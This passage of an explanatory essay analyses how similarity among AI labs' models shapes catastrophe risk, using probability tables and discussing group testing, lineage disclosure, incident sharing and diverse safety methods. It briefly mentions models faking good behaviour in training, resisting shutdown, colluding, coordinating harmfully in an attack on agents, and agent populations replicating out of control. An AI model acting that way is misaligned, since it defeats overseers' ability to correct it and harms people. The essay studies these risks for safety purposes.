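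Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of building a system that fails dangerously. The 10% is illustrative and is not an estimate of the real risk. If the labs fail independently,

chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%,

chance that all four fail = 0.1⁴ = 0.01%.

If their failures are perfectly correlated, the four labs amount to one lab, and the chance of at least one failure and the chance of four are both 10%. If a common cause instead settles all four outcomes half the time and the labs fail independently the other half, the chance of at least one failure is 22.2% and the chance of four is 5.0%. Any two labs' failures then have a correlation of 0.5, the same as for the two code checkers at the start.

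The same arithmetic gives the chance of catastrophe when it takes two or three failures:

| Failures needed for catastrophe | Independent labs | Even mix | Perfectly correlated labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34.4% | 22.2% | 10% |
| Two | 5.2% | 7.6% | 10% |
| Three | 0.4% | 5.2% | 10% |
| All four | 0.01% | 5.0% | 10% |

At these odds, likeness helps only when one failure is enough. (If each lab's chance of failure were above about 23%, it would also help when two were needed.)

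Misuse is the clearest example of harm from one failure. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, even if the other three refuse. Other harms require more than one model to fail, because a working model could prevent them. For example, a company might use one lab's model to detect a break-in by another lab's model. Some safety researchers worry that as AI gradually takes over more of the economy, many systems could fail together during a war or a financial crisis. People could recover from any one system's failure, but perhaps not from many at once.

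Someone unsure which kind of harm to expect can combine the top and bottom rows. Let w be the chance that one failure is enough, and suppose that otherwise all four labs must fail. Then

risk with independent labs = 0.344w + 0.0001(1 − w),

while the risk with perfectly correlated labs is 10% either way. The two are equal when w is about 29%, so above that likeness lowers the total risk. At even odds, independent labs carry a risk of 17.2%. Likeness multiplies the risk a thousandfold in the bottom row and divides it by only about three in the top one, but the top row involves more percentage points.

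### Why likeness might be fortunate

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe consider it lucky that the leading labs train the same kind of network on much the same text for much the same purpose. Their first reason, illustrated in the top row of the table, is that four labs doing one thing have fewer ways to go wrong than four labs doing different things. On this view, the lab with the most unusual methods adds the most risk, even if it trails the others. If each lab has a 10% chance of failing, and three labs are perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one fails is also 10%. Adding a fourth lab just like them leaves that chance unchanged, but adding an unrelated one raises it to 19%.

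They also argue that one research effort can cover every lab. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, would have much more to do if each lab used a different architecture. And when someone discovers a flaw, every lab can fix it.

This last advantage could be large. Suppose each lab's safety team has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in time. If the four labs are unrelated, each team cuts its own lab's risk from 10% to 5%, and the chance of at least one failure falls from 34.4% to 18.5%. If all four labs have the same flaw, four teams are looking for it. As long as they search independently and tell one another what they find, all four miss it only one time in 16, which cuts the risk from 10% to 0.6%.

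Both conditions are hard to meet. If the labs have copied one another's tests as well as their models, the four teams may look for flaws in the same places, and the risk could be as high as 5%. If the team that finds the flaw keeps it secret, the other three labs don't benefit.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the comparison with a single-crop farm is not enough to show that algorithmic monoculture is bad. It also questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. The paper deals with decisions such as hiring and lending, and little of it bears on catastrophe, but its warning about the farming analogy also applies to likeness between AI labs.

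### What likeness costs

Labs that are alike also share the flaws nobody has found. When one surfaces, there may be no unaffected model to switch to, or to compare with the others to work out what went wrong. Independent failures are more likely to come one at a time, so if the first is survivable, the other labs can learn from it.

Likeness also makes models weaker checks on one another. Tieman and Markou cite the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity and rarely refused. They conclude that a population of near-identical agents can fail together. This was an extreme case of likeness, because the agents came from one lab.

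Finance offers a rough idea of how much protection is lost when agents are alike. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much money a firm would have to set aside per agent to cover its losses 99% of the time. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 each, because the agents rarely suffer large losses at the same time. If they share a base model, each needs about five times $153. These numbers come from a modelled example, not real losses, but similar failures have happened in real markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

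Copying may also make an unsafe method hard to replace. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven ways of making AI safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that three inexpensive methods (reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor) would all be vulnerable to the same five conditions. These include a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as they are to produce.

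Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a common starting point, since all three methods are additions to the usual sequence of pretraining followed by post-training. A lab that combines them therefore gets far less protection than it would expect from three separate layers. Their findings are judgements about methods, not experimental results, and they call the analysis exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In the discussion, they warn that one alternative, in which a human splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the summary they say it is prone to neither.

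The cheap methods cost less partly because every lab already has the staff and software for them. Each lab that copies them makes it more expensive for the next lab to try an alternative, even if most researchers come to think the alternative would be safer.

### How racing changes the odds

The four-lab calculation holds each lab's chance of failure at 10%, but copying can change that number. When a rival can reproduce an advance within months, a lab that spends those months on extra testing may lose its lead, so every lab has a reason to test less. In the top row of the table, perfectly correlated labs remain safer than independent labs at 10% until racing pushes their common chance of failure above 34.4%. In the bottom row, correlated labs are already less safe at 10%, and racing adds to the risk.

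Independent labs can also be safer as a group than identical ones if each takes more care. Four independent labs that each have a 2.6% chance of failure have a 10% chance of at least one failure, the same as four perfectly correlated labs that each have a 10% chance. If slower imitation gave labs enough time to cut their own risk by about three-quarters, the advantage of likeness in the top row would disappear.

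Copying also changes how many labs there are. If eight labs each have an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 57%. Real copies are not exact, so defenders of likeness can't rely on the argument that exact copies add no new ways to fail. Capabilities have generally spread faster than safety frameworks, and a distilled model doesn't automatically keep its teacher's safeguards. A lab that copies a leader's capabilities but not its precautions increases the number of dangerous systems without matching the leader on safety.

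Copying a good safety practice lowers the risk of catastrophe. If every lab adopts a method that halves its chance of failure, the risk falls in every row of the table, as long as the method doesn't also make the labs' remaining failures much more alike.

### Which proposals would help?

Making labs less alike would reduce the risk in the lower rows of the table but increase it in the top row. Lowering each lab's own chance of failure would help in every row. Labs could also get some benefits of variety without adding new dangerous systems, for instance by using an unusual model only to check others.

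#### Testing models as a group

Safety tests usually measure how often each model fails. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue for also testing how few attacks would break most models in a group. In their experiment with small language models, this group measure fell noticeably after about 5% of a pass through the teacher's data, while individual robustness did so only after about 15%. Group tests might therefore give an earlier warning, although part of the fall in the group measure may reflect a general weakening of the models.

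A tester could measure how correlated ordinary failures are by running every lab's model through the same scenarios and recording which models fail in each. Suppose two models each fail in one scenario out of 1,000. Over 10,000 scenarios, they would fail together about 0.01 times if their failures were independent, and about five times if the correlation were 0.5. A modest test can therefore detect strong correlation even when failures are rare, but only in the kinds of situation the tester thought to include.

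The main drawbacks of testing labs' models together are lost secrecy and delay. Labs would have to give unreleased models to a common tester, and a lab that finished early might have to wait for its rivals or accept a comparison with their older models. It is also unclear who would act on a bad result. If four models each pass but too often fail in the same cases, no single lab has obviously done anything wrong.

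Groups of copies need testing too. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes "ecological red teaming", which studies how whole populations of agents might grow out of control. In its mathematical model, a population of 16 agents may be unable to replicate itself even though a larger population of the same agents can. The paper recommends that labs increase the number of agents gradually and measure their abilities along the way, which would slow deployment. The model covers one AI system working with copies of itself, so it doesn't show whether a mixture of different labs' agents would be safer.

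#### Disclosing where models come from

Labs could disclose each model's lineage, meaning the base model it started from and the models used to teach or grade it. A bank could then see, for example, that its two checkers are built on the same open-weight model.

Lineage is only a rough guide to which models will fail together. Models from different companies make almost as many of the same errors as models from the same company, so disclosing lineage might reassure buyers too much. Disclosure would be most useful for identifying products built on the same pretrained model, since those share many more jailbreaks than separately trained ones.

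Disclosing which other models' outputs they trained on would require labs to give up some secrecy, and the labs with the most to hide would be the least likely to comply. A lab that distilled a rival's model against its terms of service won't volunteer the fact. Other labs may not know exactly which models produced the data they bought. Confidential disclosure to a government tester would protect trade secrets but wouldn't solve either problem.

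Outsiders can partly avoid the need for disclosure by measuring variety from models' outputs. One way is to estimate an effective number of models. Tieman and Markou do this with the Vendi score, which counts near-duplicates as less than two. For four models that are all equally similar to one another, with similarity s between 0 and 1,

effective number = exp(−a ln a − 3b ln b), where a = (1 + 3s)/4 and b = (1 − s)/4.

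The effective number of models is 4 if the four have nothing in common (similarity s = 0) and 1 if they are identical. At s = 0.8 it is only 1.8, so a buyer who consults all four gets less variety than two unrelated models would provide.

The answer depends entirely on what kind of similarity goes into the formula, and even Tieman and Markou's compression measure predicts joint errors only weakly. They think this is partly because the 20 providers in their sample vary so little.

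#### Sharing incidents and fixes

The case for sharing information about incidents is the clearest, because it can lower every lab's own chance of failure. If labs are as alike as the evidence suggests, a warning from one is also more likely to help the others.

Current rules don't ensure that this happens. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, government testers and break-in victims. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

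The labs have started to cooperate on their own. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety problems with its two main rivals. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three plan to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The body might pass warnings between them faster than a regulator could. But the labs that most need a warning may be outside the group, and nobody outside it could force a member to report an embarrassing incident.

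A full report reveals some of a lab's secrets and can help attackers if it comes out before everyone has fixed the flaw. If all the labs install the same fix, an attack that gets around it would also work against all of them. They can reduce this danger by sharing the description of the flaw and letting each lab design its own repair, but the repairs would then be slower and sometimes worse.

#### Supporting different technical approaches

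Dung and Mai think the most promising alternatives have a high "safety tax", the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Private labs probably won't accept this tax because they are afraid of falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding.

They also see promise in combining two methods that need fewer resources. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice. Representation engineering involves finding and changing patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They think each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both remain vulnerable if a model behaves well in training and badly in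 new situations.

Buying ordinary models from more companies would do much less, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* concludes from its simulated markets.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide a little evidence that deeper differences help. Of the three groups of digit-recognition programs they compared, the one with varied architectures took the most attacks to break. Its members were more accurate on average than those in the most uniform group (99.2% against 98.0%), so they may also have been stronger individually. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that variety among models slows the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. It too relied on small-scale experiments, because training many frontier models would be far too expensive.

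A new approach still adds a new way to fail, which matters if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Dung and Mai suggest an option that largely avoids this problem, which is to develop safety methods and keep them in reserve in case the standard approach turns out to have a serious flaw, such as producing models that resist being shut down. American seed producers had this kind of reserve in 1970 because they could still remove tassels by hand. Maintaining one for AI would cost money for years without improving a lab's products, which is another reason to expect governments would have to pay for it.

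#### Training against joint errors

Developers could also try to train several models so that they rarely all fail on the same case. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove that this is sometimes possible even when all the models learn from one dataset.

Their main theorem concerns a learning method with some randomness in it, such as a random starting point. Let q be the chance that one run of the method gets a particular case wrong. Suppose the method is also stable: if two runs use the same random choices on different samples of data, they disagree about the case with probability at most ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

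chance that k separate runs all get the case wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

The proof treats unlucky random choices and unlucky datasets separately. A set of random choices is bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than half of the possible datasets. Since the average error is q, at most a fraction 2q of the sets can be bad. Stability ensures that, on most datasets, at most a fraction √ρ of the sets depart from their usual answer. On those datasets, a new run therefore fails with probability at most 2q + √ρ. Each run makes fresh random choices, so the probability that all k runs fail is at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

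For example, if q is 5% and ρ is one in 10,000, four runs all fail on the case at most 0.015% of the time on at least 99% of datasets. But a method this stable can need an enormous amount of data, because the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million here. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that training each model on a separate sample is usually more practical. Four models would then need only four times as much data, and all four would fail on the case 0.0006% of the time.

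A developer with no extra data can split what it has. In the worst case, two models trained on separate halves both fail less often than a single model trained on all the data fails. But each of the two will tend to be less accurate than the single model, and a lab that sells only one chatbot has little reason to accept that.

Fresh randomness can't fill a gap in the data, such as the missing group of loan applicants described earlier. Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing the chance of joint failure to γ can require log(1/γ) times as much data. Reducing the chance of missing that group to 1% takes about 4.6 times the baseline amount, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times.

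A shared pretrained model causes a similar problem. If one base model in ten has a blind spot that later training can't remove, there is a 10% chance that four products built on the same base will all have it. With four independently trained bases, the chance is 0.01%, as in the bottom row of the table.

The theorem covers yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments. They leave for future work both extending the approach to text generation and designing training that penalises joint errors directly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier methods that train an ensemble's members to share fewer vulnerabilities. A single company could use such methods for its own model and the model that checks it. To do the same, rival labs would have to show one another their models' errors during training, and these are among the details they most want to keep secret.
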